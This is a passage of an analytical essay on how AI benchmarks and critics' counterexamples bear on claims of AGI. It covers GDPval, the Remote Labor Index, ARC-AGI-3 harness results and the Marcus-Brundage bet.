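Adversarial selection is good for finding where a system fails, but random selection is better for estimating how often it fails. Suppose that a critic tries 20 tasks from the list of 10,000 and the system fails every one. The failure rate on the whole list could be as low as 0.2% or as high as 60% or more, because the critic was looking for failures. Humanity's Last Exam was also selected adversarially, since it kept only questions that leading models of the time had answered wrongly. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% on it, according to AGI Society, but this doesn't mean that Astra gets 43% of academic questions wrong.

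Passing tasks that critics expected a system to fail is stronger evidence of its ability than passing random ones. Suppose a system fails 1% of all tasks, but critics guess its weaknesses well enough that it fails 10% of the tasks they pick. Its chance of passing 30 of their tasks in a row is 0.9^30, or about 4%, roughly the same as its chance of passing 300 random ones. Shieber likewise notes that a judge who adapts each new test to the machine's earlier answers may need far fewer tests. This calculation requires an estimate of how good the critics are at finding failures, and their record against earlier models gives some indication. If the last model failed half of a critic's tasks and the new one fails none, the new one has probably improved a good deal.

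Both methods also require trust in whoever chose the tasks. Shieber points out that a person who only reads the transcript of a Turing test can't tell whether the judge kept to subjects the machine handles well. He calls this a "cooked demo". Product launches raise the same suspicion, and so do critics' collections of mistakes, since readers don't know how many correct answers the critic left out.

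In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposes the Turing-AGI Test, which lies between the two methods. A judge designs several days of work for a test subject, which is either an AI system or a skilled professional. The subject has a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as Zoom. The judge might train the subject as a call-centre operator, for example, then have it take calls and give it feedback. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. Ng wants the judge to keep the task secret until the test, so that developers cannot tune their models to it.

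The judge's freedom makes the test partly adversarial, but the human comparison keeps it fair. A task that no professional could do would not count against the machine. The system must also learn the job from a few days of training, which requires something close to the ability that Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI lacks. The test's weakness is its small sample. Ng doesn't say how many jobs a system must pass, and several days of work still cover only one job. If judges drew ten jobs at random and the system passed them all, it could still fail up to 26% of such jobs, at 95% confidence.

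Testers could draw occupations at random from an official list and let a hostile judge design the work in each one. Random selection would keep the judge from returning to the same known weakness every time and the developer from preparing for a particular task.

### Two samples of real work

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a sample of paid work than most tests do. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each sector, the occupations with the highest total pay among those that people do mostly on a computer. People in these 44 occupations, out of 831 with official wage data, together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. One task is to draw a stage plan for a touring band, showing where every microphone and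 loudspeaker goes. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average.

For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the expert 47.6% of the time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, reports a score of 84.9% for GPT-5.5. The remaining 15.1% includes good work that was slightly worse than the expert's, so a loss is not necessarily a failure. Two equally good experts would each match or beat the other in about half the comparisons or a little more, so 84.9% is well above an expert's level on these tasks.

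Newer results compare models only with one another, so they don't show how often a model would beat a professional. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks models by their work on GDPval tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with a rating of 1866, on a scale that sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. By the usual formula for such ratings, it would win about 82% of comparisons with that model.

Patwardhan and colleagues chose the occupations by a rule but had experts choose the tasks, so the rule of three doesn't apply even within the 44 occupations. Patwardhan and colleagues say they left out manual work and tasks that involve a lot of unwritten knowledge, personal data, specialised company software or communication with other people. They also give the model all the information it needs at the start, whereas employees often have to find out what the task is. When they gave models less context,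 the models did worse.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on projects from the freelance market. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 fields, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours. Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, puts the median project at about 11.5 hours and $200. It chose freelance work because each project is complete in itself and comes with a brief, a price and a product to deliver. The fields include architecture, 3D modelling, video, audio and data analysis, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Human evaluators decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's.

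Import AI (2026) reports that the best system managed this for 2.5% of the projects in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026. That is an increase from 6 projects to about 39. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports scores of 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on one sample of real, valuable computer work and 6.3% on another, made up of freelance projects. Both scores are the share of tasks on which human judges rated its work at least as good as a professional's. Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks, since the freelance projects involve more design and media work and tend to take longer. Someone who saw only one score might think that GPT-5.5 could do most computer work or hardly any, depending on which score it was.

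Neither sample covers whole jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness. But they argue that even high scores would not show that AI could take over entire digital professions, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained. An accountant's work includes discovering that a client has asked for the wrong report, which neither benchmark does much to test.

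### Whether abilities rise together

Performance on a sample of one kind of task predicts performance on other kinds only if the abilities they require are correlated. In people they usually are. Psychologists study these correlations with factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of underlying quantities, or factors, that would explain why people who do well on one test tend to do well on others.

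Researchers have found a similar pattern in language models. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests and found that scores on different tests were positively correlated, with a strong general factor. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling, explained the results better than one. Both studies suggest that a model that does better than other models on some of these tests will probably do better on the rest.

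But these studies compare models with one another, and larger models with more training do better at almost everything. That would produce a general factor even if each model's abilities were very uneven. Similarly, reading and swimming are correlated among children of different ages because older children do both better, but a ten-year-old who reads well for her age may not be able to swim.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model outscored its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every test of ability for which it lists both scores, though OpenAI chose which tests to list. The score rose from 83.0% to 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and from 18.1% to 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of office-software workflows. Anyone who expected Astra to be as good at office workflows as at mathematics would have been badly wrong, even though it improved at both.

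A strong general factor can also exist alongside endless unrelated failures. Factor analysis splits each test score into a part the factors explain and a leftover part, and normally treats the leftover parts as independent of each other. If the remaining failures were independent in this way, better models would still do better on average, but nobody could predict which tasks they would fail.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) goes further and puts models and benchmarks on a single scale. Each model gets one number for capability, and each benchmark gets one for difficulty and another for how sharply scores rise as capability increases. This makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. If failures were independent of one another, the method could still predict a model's average score on a large benchmark, because the oddities of individual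 tasks would mostly cancel out, but it could not predict the result on a single task, which is what a critic usually names.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated each question on 18 scales for how much it required things such as reasoning or knowledge. They then used these ratings and a model's results on some questions to predict whether it would succeed on others. The predictions were good, even for tasks and benchmarks they hadn't used to build the predictor. Many of the failures in their data therefore followed a pattern related to what the questions required.

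This is the best evidence that a sample can be informative about untested tasks, although it comes from 15 language models and text questions. It also suggests how a critic could find better counterexamples. The failures that count most against generality are on tasks rated undemanding on every scale, because the system's other results suggest that it should succeed at them, whereas anyone would predict failures on very demanding tasks.

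Whether failures are independent can greatly affect a score. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports results for GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about long professional documents. A model gets credit for a task only if its answer meets every criterion. GPT-6 Astra led with 33.2%. Suppose, for illustration, that each task has 12 criteria and a model meets 91% of them overall. If its failures are independent, it will meet all 12 on only 0.91^12 of the tasks, or about 32%. If it instead fails every criterion on 9% of the tasks and none on the rest, it will get full credit on 91%.

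Whether the failures share a cause also affects how easily the critic can publish a new one every Monday. If the 100 failures are unrelated, the critic has to try about 100 random tasks to find each one. If they all come from one weakness, such as forgetting what happened last week, the critic can produce them easily, but they amount to one failure and the developer may be able to fix them together.

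Correlation between results also makes a sample less informative than its size suggests. GDPval has 30 tasks in each of 44 occupations, but a model that does one legal task well is more likely to do the next one well. Even if the experts had chosen the 1,320 tasks at random, a correlation of 0.2 between results within an occupation would make them about as informative as 194 unrelated tasks.

### A formal argument against any certificate of AGI

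In January 2026, *The Relativity of AGI* gave a mathematical version of the argument against generalising from samples. It defines AGI by nine conditions, including breadth, learning, transfer to new tasks and robustness. To meet the breadth condition, a system must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ on a task drawn from a stated distribution, where δ is the tolerated failure rate.

One of the theorems is that a system can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof puts all the probability on a task that the system does well, then puts it all on a task that it does badly. GPT-5.5's two scores provide a less artificial example. It would score 45.6% if work were half GDPval tasks and half freelance projects, and 77% if work were 90% GDPval tasks and 10% freelance projects.

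Another theorem concerns the lowest average score a system could get under any distribution of tasks. This is its score on its worst task, because a distribution can consist entirely of that task. Letting a critic choose the distribution is therefore equivalent to letting them choose the task, so the long-tail objection applies again in full.

*The Relativity of AGI* also concludes that an arbitrarily small change of distribution can make a system stop being AGI. The proof gives extra weight to a task that the system fails, but this works only if the added weight exceeds the gap between the system's failure rate and the tolerated rate. If the definition tolerates a 5% failure rate and the system fails 1% of the time, the task would have to make up more than 4% of everything the system does, which is a large change. A very small change is enough only if the system barely meets the standard.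 The proof that no system can be robust to every kind of disturbance contains a related mistake. It assumes that any failure exceeds the tolerated rate, which is true only if that rate is zero.

The next result is that no finite sample can reliably decide whether a system is AGI under every possible distribution. This is right about borderline cases, since nobody could tell a failure rate of 4.99% from one of 5.01% with 300 tasks. But the proof adds a failing task whose weight is above the tolerated rate, and such a task is often easy to detect. If the tolerance is 5% and the weight is 6%, the chance that 300 random tasks would miss it is 0.94^300, or about 1 in 100 million. Borderline cases can be handled as Shieber did, by leaving a gap between a clear pass and a clear failure and accepting that some systems will fall in it.

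The last argument uses Rice's theorem (1953). Roughly, the theorem is that no program can examine the code of every other program and always decide correctly whether that program's behaviour has a given property. *The Relativity of AGI* concludes that no procedure can certify AGI correctly in every case, including a procedure that a system runs on itself.

Rice's theorem probably doesn't apply here. The theorem depends on programs that may run forever, whereas the paper's definition gives every system a fixed budget of time and memory. With a finite list of tasks, testers could in principle run the system on each one and count the failures. Even where the theorem does apply, it rules out only a method that works for all systems. For example, no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, but programmers often prove that a particular one will.

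It is still reasonable to demand that anyone who claims AGI state the distribution of tasks, the standard of success and the budget. This demand doesn't need the theorems about undecidability. It also doesn't support the paper's claim that predictions of when AGI will arrive are category errors, because a forecaster who specifies these things has made an ordinary prediction.

### Self-driving cars

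People had the same kind of argument about self-driving cars. After every successful trip, critics could name another situation the car wouldn't handle, such as a flooded road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Companies never settled whether a car could drive everywhere, yet Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that autonomous vehicles have now reached mass-scale deployment with promising early safety records. It also says that robots in general still struggle in unstructured surroundings.

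AGI Society's survey of tests includes research by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, that compares its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers. In 2025, Waymo's researchers reported that its cars had driven 56.7 million miles without a human at the wheel, with about 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than they would have expected from human drivers in the same areas.

Road deaths in the United States run at slightly more than one per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its robotaxis' rate was below one per 100 million. Human drivers would have caused less than one death on average in 56.7 million miles, so a robotaxi record of that length could provide good evidence about injuries but very little about deaths. The injury figures would still be correct even if a critic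 collected many videos of robotaxis stuck in car parks.

Driving is easier to measure than general intelligence. Failures can be counted per mile, a unit that nobody can inflate by dividing one failure into a thousand, and nobody has an equivalent unit for tasks in general. Police and insurers also record crashes, and human drivers use the same streets, so self-driving cars can be compared with people who face the same conditions.

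The claim that a car "drives anywhere" remains as open-ended as the claim that an AI "does any task". Waymo's cars operate only in areas the company has prepared for, and no number of miles in Phoenix would show that they could manage an unmapped mountain track in a snowstorm. When the company starts service in a snowy city, it makes a new claim, which it can test by counting crashes there.

AI companies could publish records of the same kind, listing the occupations in which a system works without supervision, its number of serious errors per thousand jobs, and the error rate of people who do those jobs. A critic could still name an unlisted occupation, and the company would have no evidence about the system's performance there until it had tried the system in that occupation.

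## What became of the failures critics named

For decades, critics have been naming things that AI can't do, so we can check what happened to those failures. For each one, we need to know whether the critic said in advance what would count as success, whether AI then achieved it, and what the critic concluded.

| Failure | Who named it | Condition set in advance | When AI met it |
|---|---|---|---|
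| Beating everyone at chess | Douglas Hofstadter, 1979 | Beat the best human | 1997 |
| Winograd schemas | Hector Levesque, 2011 | 90% for a prize in 2016 | 2019, after the contest |
| Everyday reasoning prompts | Gary Marcus, 2020 | None | Most of them by 2022 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | François Chollet, 2019 | 85% for a prize from 2024 | December 2024, but above the prize's cost limit |
| ARC-AGI-2 | ARC Prize, 2025 | 85% for a prize | 2026 |
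| ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize, 2026 | Match human efficiency on new games | September 2026, with OpenAI's harness only |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, 2025 | None | Best score rose from 8% to 74.2% |
| Ten varied tasks | Marcus and Miles Brundage, 2024 | Eight of ten by the end of 2027 | Not yet |

### Chess, pronouns and cranberry juice

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter guessed that a program that could beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry. After Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov in 1996, he told the *New York Times* that he had been wrong to think chess required thought, but he did not concede that the machine could think.

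Winograd schemas are pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy. If we change "big" to "small", "it" means the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both, so Levesque, a computer scientist, expected a machine to need common sense to get both right. In 2012, he, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern wrote that anything that answered a series of these questions correctly was very probably thinking in the full sense we reserve for people. They called this the strongest form of their view.

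The best entry in a 2016 Winograd schema contest scored 58%, but by 2019 language models that researchers had trained on similar sentences were scoring above 90%. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), which Davis and Morgenstern wrote with Marcus and two other researchers, accepted that machines had beaten the test but not that they had common sense. This meant giving up the 2012 claim, which would have required the researchers to say that the models were thinking. *WinoGrande* (2019), by Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues, offers some support for their view. One model scored 90.1% on the original schemas but only 79.1% on a larger new set, on which people scored 94%.

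Marcus tested language models with prompts but set no passing score. In January 2020, he asked GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to finish a sentence about what starts when someone drops matches on logs and kindling, and it wrote "ick". Later that year, he and Davis gave its successor, GPT-3, a story about a thirsty person who accidentally adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies.

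In 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander tried the GPT-2 prompts on GPT-3, and the GPT-3 prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. The later model got most of them right each time. Marcus replied that models still made the same kinds of mistakes on other examples. Both findings could be correct, because Marcus had not said how many prompts a model had to get right or how testers should choose new ones. The successes were also ambiguous, since the later models may have been trained on the published prompts.

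### The first two versions of ARC-AGI

In 2019 Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published a set of puzzles later called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, so memorising answers shouldn't help. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). The best entry in a 2020 competition got about 20% by searching through huge numbers of simple programs.

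Language models became much larger over the next four years but hardly improved on these puzzles. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the cost limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. Unlike earlier language models, it reasoned at length before answering.

Chollet called the result a breakthrough but denied that o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. Before the next version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, came out, he predicted that o3 might score below 30% on it, while a smart person would score above 95% without training. The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored under 3%. It was not identical to the model he had tested, but his forecast was still a good one.

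Chollet's theory about *why* models failed also held up fairly well. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's technical paper on the third version of the benchmark, reports that language models without a reasoning stage still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. He was therefore right that making such models larger would not be enough, though anyone who concluded that AI companies had no other way to improve their models was wrong.

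ARC-AGI-2 kept the coloured grids but used harder rules. People need about 300 seconds for a typical puzzle, up from 30 on the first version. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize (2025) reported that the winning competition entry had scored 24%, at 20 cents a puzzle. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle. The company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54% by having it repeatedly check and revise its answers, for about $30 a puzzle.

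*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 four competition teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI puzzles. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes the win as the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. It came 21 months after ARC Prize released the benchmark.

The scores may exaggerate how well AI systems handle unfamiliar puzzles. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize noticed that its reasoning used the correct colour for each number, although it hadn't been given the colours. The model had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC data. Keeping the test puzzles private stops developers from training on the answers, but they can still generate millions of similar puzzles and train on those. ARC Prize thinks something like this happened with both versions, though it can't tell whether it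 was deliberate or how much it helped.

Some very small programs also did surprisingly well. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, which has 76,000 adjustable numbers, compared with many billions in a leading language model. It gets no training before it is given a puzzle, yet it solved 20% of a set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. A larger but still tiny model got 45%. Neither can do much else, so a good ARC score alone is weak evidence of general ability. It means more when the same system also succeeds at many unrelated tasks.

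### From below 1% to 99.9% in five months

ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has a few possible moves, such as pressing one of five keys or clicking on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summarised the first results as 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four models in the technical paper, at 0.50%.

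These percentages measure efficiency as well as success:

*Score for a level = (actions a typical successful person needed ÷ actions the AI needed)²*

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that doesn't finish gets nothing. Later levels count for more, and beating the person earns a small, capped bonus. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that testers stop a model after five times the human number of actions, so any level it finishes earns at least (1/5)² = 4%. A total below 1% therefore means that the models failed to finish most of the levels, not just that they used too many actions.

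ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined how two models from the spring failed, with scores of 0.43% and 0.18%. They often identified what a button did without working out how it helped to win, or treated the game as a familiar one, such as Tetris or Breakout. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions with a false theory of what clicking did. The theory was useless on the second level, but the model kept acting on it and never recovered.

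By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had raised the best verified score to 7.78% (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September with scores of 62.7% and 99.9%.

### The two harnesses

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it wrote in its last reply. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features for managing long conversations. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it becomes too long.

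| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning made hardly any difference. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000. Most of Astra's failures with the standard harness therefore seem to come from losing track of what it has already worked out.

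Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Constantin objects that Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. With the standard harness for both, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, still an eightfold improvement in about two months. But the headline's claim that the score came from the harness and *not the model* goes too far. To find out how much of the 99.9% was due to Astra, testers would have to run Sol with the same adapter.

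ARC Prize had originally said that its official leaderboard would not use harnesses, and *ARC-AGI-3* shows why. Researchers at Duke University designed a harness around three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but left it at 0% on a different one. The researchers had supplied some of the intelligence themselves, and their ideas did not work on every game. Zeng and colleagues later got about 99% on the public games with a harness that makes models write each game's rules as a program and test it, though they reran low-scoring games with a second model and kept the better score. The public games are also easier than the private ones on which ARC Prize tested Astra.

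OpenAI's adapter is different because it contains no strategies for playing ARC games. The technical paper had predicted that the most general ideas from harnesses would end up in AI companies' own products, and memory management is a good example. Memory management also makes the comparison with people fairer in one respect, because the people who played the games had no notepads but could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier.

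The standard harness is better for comparing companies because every model gets the same interface. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with this harness. That is reasonable, but ARC Prize did not test people who could remember only their own notes, so it has no human score for those conditions. It now publishes results for both the standard harness and adapters. According to Faisal, in December GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. Critics can still point to a gap, but it is much smaller than in March.

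### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that at least two of the about ten people who tried each game finished it, and no one had to finish every game. On the 25 public games, people made 342 attempts and completed 145, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of fourteen finished one of the hardest. The slogan therefore compared each AI with a panel of people, which exaggerated the gap between AI and an ordinary adult. Even so, the gap was enormous in March, when models could hardly finish any games.

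The standard for efficiency is also more demanding than it sounds, because it leaves out everyone who got stuck. For each level, it is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player, but changed this after the launch because one lucky choice early in a game could determine the standard. The new standard and a slightly more generous cap on level scores together raised AI scores by only about half a percentage point.

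With the adapter, Astra beat this standard, averaging 51.7% fewer actions per level. ARC Prize had predicted the opposite. It now explains that brute-force search programs still waste many actions, but that a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands a game. This fits the failures from the spring, when models didn't understand the games at all.

### How ARC Prize responded

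In the spring, ARC Prize wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." After September, it could no longer cite the dataset as proof of that, at least for Astra with its adapter. ARC Prize's earlier warning that a top score would not prove AGI still makes sense if learning new games is necessary but not sufficient for AGI. In ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* (2026), Toby Walsh similarly says the benchmark measures only a specific part of AGI, and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it.

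If a system fails a necessary condition for AGI, a critic can cite that failure as evidence that AGI hasn't arrived. Once the system meets the condition, the critic needs other evidence.

ARC Prize quotes Chollet as saying that people will know AGI is here when creating tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI" becomes impossible. This test is much fairer than letting a critic name any task, because it uses ordinary people as the standard. But no one could conclusively confirm that AI had passed it, since someone might think of a suitable task tomorrow. Chollet could fix this by limiting the search, as Watkins did with the search for a cure. For example, he could agree to concede if a well-funded team looked for such a task for a year and found none.

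That search may be getting harder. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, ARC-AGI-2 less than two and, if we accept the adapter, ARC-AGI-3 about five months. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and wants it to test the invention of new ideas. If ordinary people don't find that test easy, ARC Prize may be running out of tasks that meet Chollet's description, which by his own standard would be evidence that AGI is close.

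### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam because leading models were scoring close to the maximum on older academic tests. When Long Phan and colleagues presented it in January 2025, the best model in their paper scored 8% on the full set of questions. Claude Fable 5.2, using tools such as web search, scored 74.2% in November 2026.

The early figure was measured without tools, so this comparison mixes test conditions, much like the one between Astra and Sol. The 8% also made AI look further behind than it was, because the makers had selected the questions adversarially. The rise is still large. Phan and colleagues had written that models might pass 50% by the end of 2025, and that a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with definite answers but would not by itself indicate AGI.

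The test's makers set no pass mark for AGI, so they had nothing to concede when scores rose. People who used the low scores as evidence that AI lacked general intelligence have to change their argument. The makers have since published a corrected set of 1,000 questions, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% in October 2026.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Marcus and Brundage agreed their bet at the end of 2024, at odds of 10:1. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten things by the end of 2027:

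1. Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes, and answer questions about it.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description.
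7. Write Pulitzer-quality books with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-quality screenplays, also with little or no help.
9. Make Nobel-quality scientific discoveries, again with little or no help.
10. Translate any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

A panel of judges decides whether a system has succeeded. Marcus told a reader that the judges have broad discretion, and that an AI would not have to settle questions that a film leaves open. Another reader noticed that the terms don't specify how often a system must succeed. A hundred legal briefs in a row without an invented case would be much better evidence than a single one, which could be luck.

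Brundage needs AI to do eight of the ten tasks to win the bet. Tasks 7, 8 and 9 are beyond nearly everyone because they require work worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel. Brundage would still lose if an AI did the other seven perfectly but none of these three. If Brundage loses, it may show only that AI has not reached the level of the most accomplished humans.

In September 2026, Marcus said that, as far as he knew, AI had done none of the ten tasks. This claim was better supported for some tasks than for others. The ARC games resemble the fourth task, and Astra learns them faster than most people do. The judges would have to decide whether small grid puzzles can represent "almost any" video game, including fast ones with complex 3D worlds.

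The tenth task also looks much closer to done than it did in 2024. AGI Society describes how an internal OpenAI model produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and Astra then put the proof into a form a computer could check. Marcus could fairly ask for a varied sample of published proofs, since the task's wording includes "any". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November is an obvious candidate for the ninth task, but it probably fails the requirement of little or no human help because Alpöge guided the work.

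Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, saying that he helped develop the definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues, then "shifted the debate" to the tasks in the bet. But he had agreed to the bet about ten months before that definition appeared, so he didn't invent the tasks to escape it. The accusation is fair only if he uses whichever standard AI currently fails. He could answer it by saying what he would conclude about a system that met only one of the two standards.

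### Tests that nobody ran on Astra

AGI Society includes a table comparing Astra with tests of general intelligence. For two of the oldest, the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, the table cites only evidence from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain. AGI Society adds that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of intelligence.

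Tests that Astra hasn't taken don't count as failures, and some of these gaps matter more than others. GPT-4.5 passed one version of the Turing test in 2025, so few people would expect Astra to have trouble with it. Whether a large language model passes the Lovelace Test depends on how complete an explanation we demand from its designers, because nobody can fully trace how it produces a particular poem. The Coffee Test, which people usually credit to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. Astra can't take it without a robot, and success would then depend partly on the robot.

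AGI Society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. A more capable internal model produced the Navier–Stokes proof, so the proof is evidence about what OpenAI can build but not about what Astra can do. By the same reasoning, a critic should not combine one model's failures at law with another's failures at driving and present the result as a description of AI.

Astra's scores on some benchmarks were far from perfect. Besides its 41.4% on AutomationBench, Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, according to AGI Society. It did better, at 72.6%, on OSWorld 2.0, which requires it to operate a computer as a person would. These figures count against AGI only if an ordinary adult would do better, and many adults would struggle with a command line.

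### Why famous failures are a biased sample

AI has overcome most of these failures, several sooner than experts expected. That record may be a poor guide to how soon it will overcome the rest, because critics made these failures famous and engineers work hardest on famous problems. Faisal reports that the 2026 ARC competitions, with nearly $1 million in prizes, attracted 8,466 teams and 98,208 entries. Nobody offers prizes for fixing ordinary failures, such as not noticing that a customer has attached the wrong invoice.

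Suppose AI has 1,000 weaknesses, 20 of them famous. Over two years, engineers fix 90% of the famous ones, while general progress removes 30% of the rest. Someone who follows only the famous weaknesses sees 18 of the 20 disappear and might expect about 100 of the 1,000 to remain. The actual number is 688, made up of 2 famous weaknesses and 686 others.

The real difference may be smaller, because a single improvement often helps with many tasks. Better memory between moves, for example, would be useful in an office as well as in a game. Comparing the same two models on different tests gives a rough idea of its size. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the score on ARC-AGI-3, the more famous test, rose by about 55 percentage points with the standard harness, while the score on AutomationBench rose by about 23. This doesn't prove that fame caused the larger gain, since the tests also differ in difficulty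 and scoring.

Critics have the opposite bias. They tend to stop mentioning failures that AI has overcome and publicise those that remain, so a list of current failures always makes it look as if AI has never overcome any. Going back to old prompts, as Alexander did, is a partial remedy. A better one would be to keep a dated archive of failures, including obscure ones from ordinary users, and test each new model on a random sample. Rewording the tasks, as Sakaguchi and colleagues in effect did with the Winograd schemas, would also help show whether a model has overcome the weakness or only learned the published examples.
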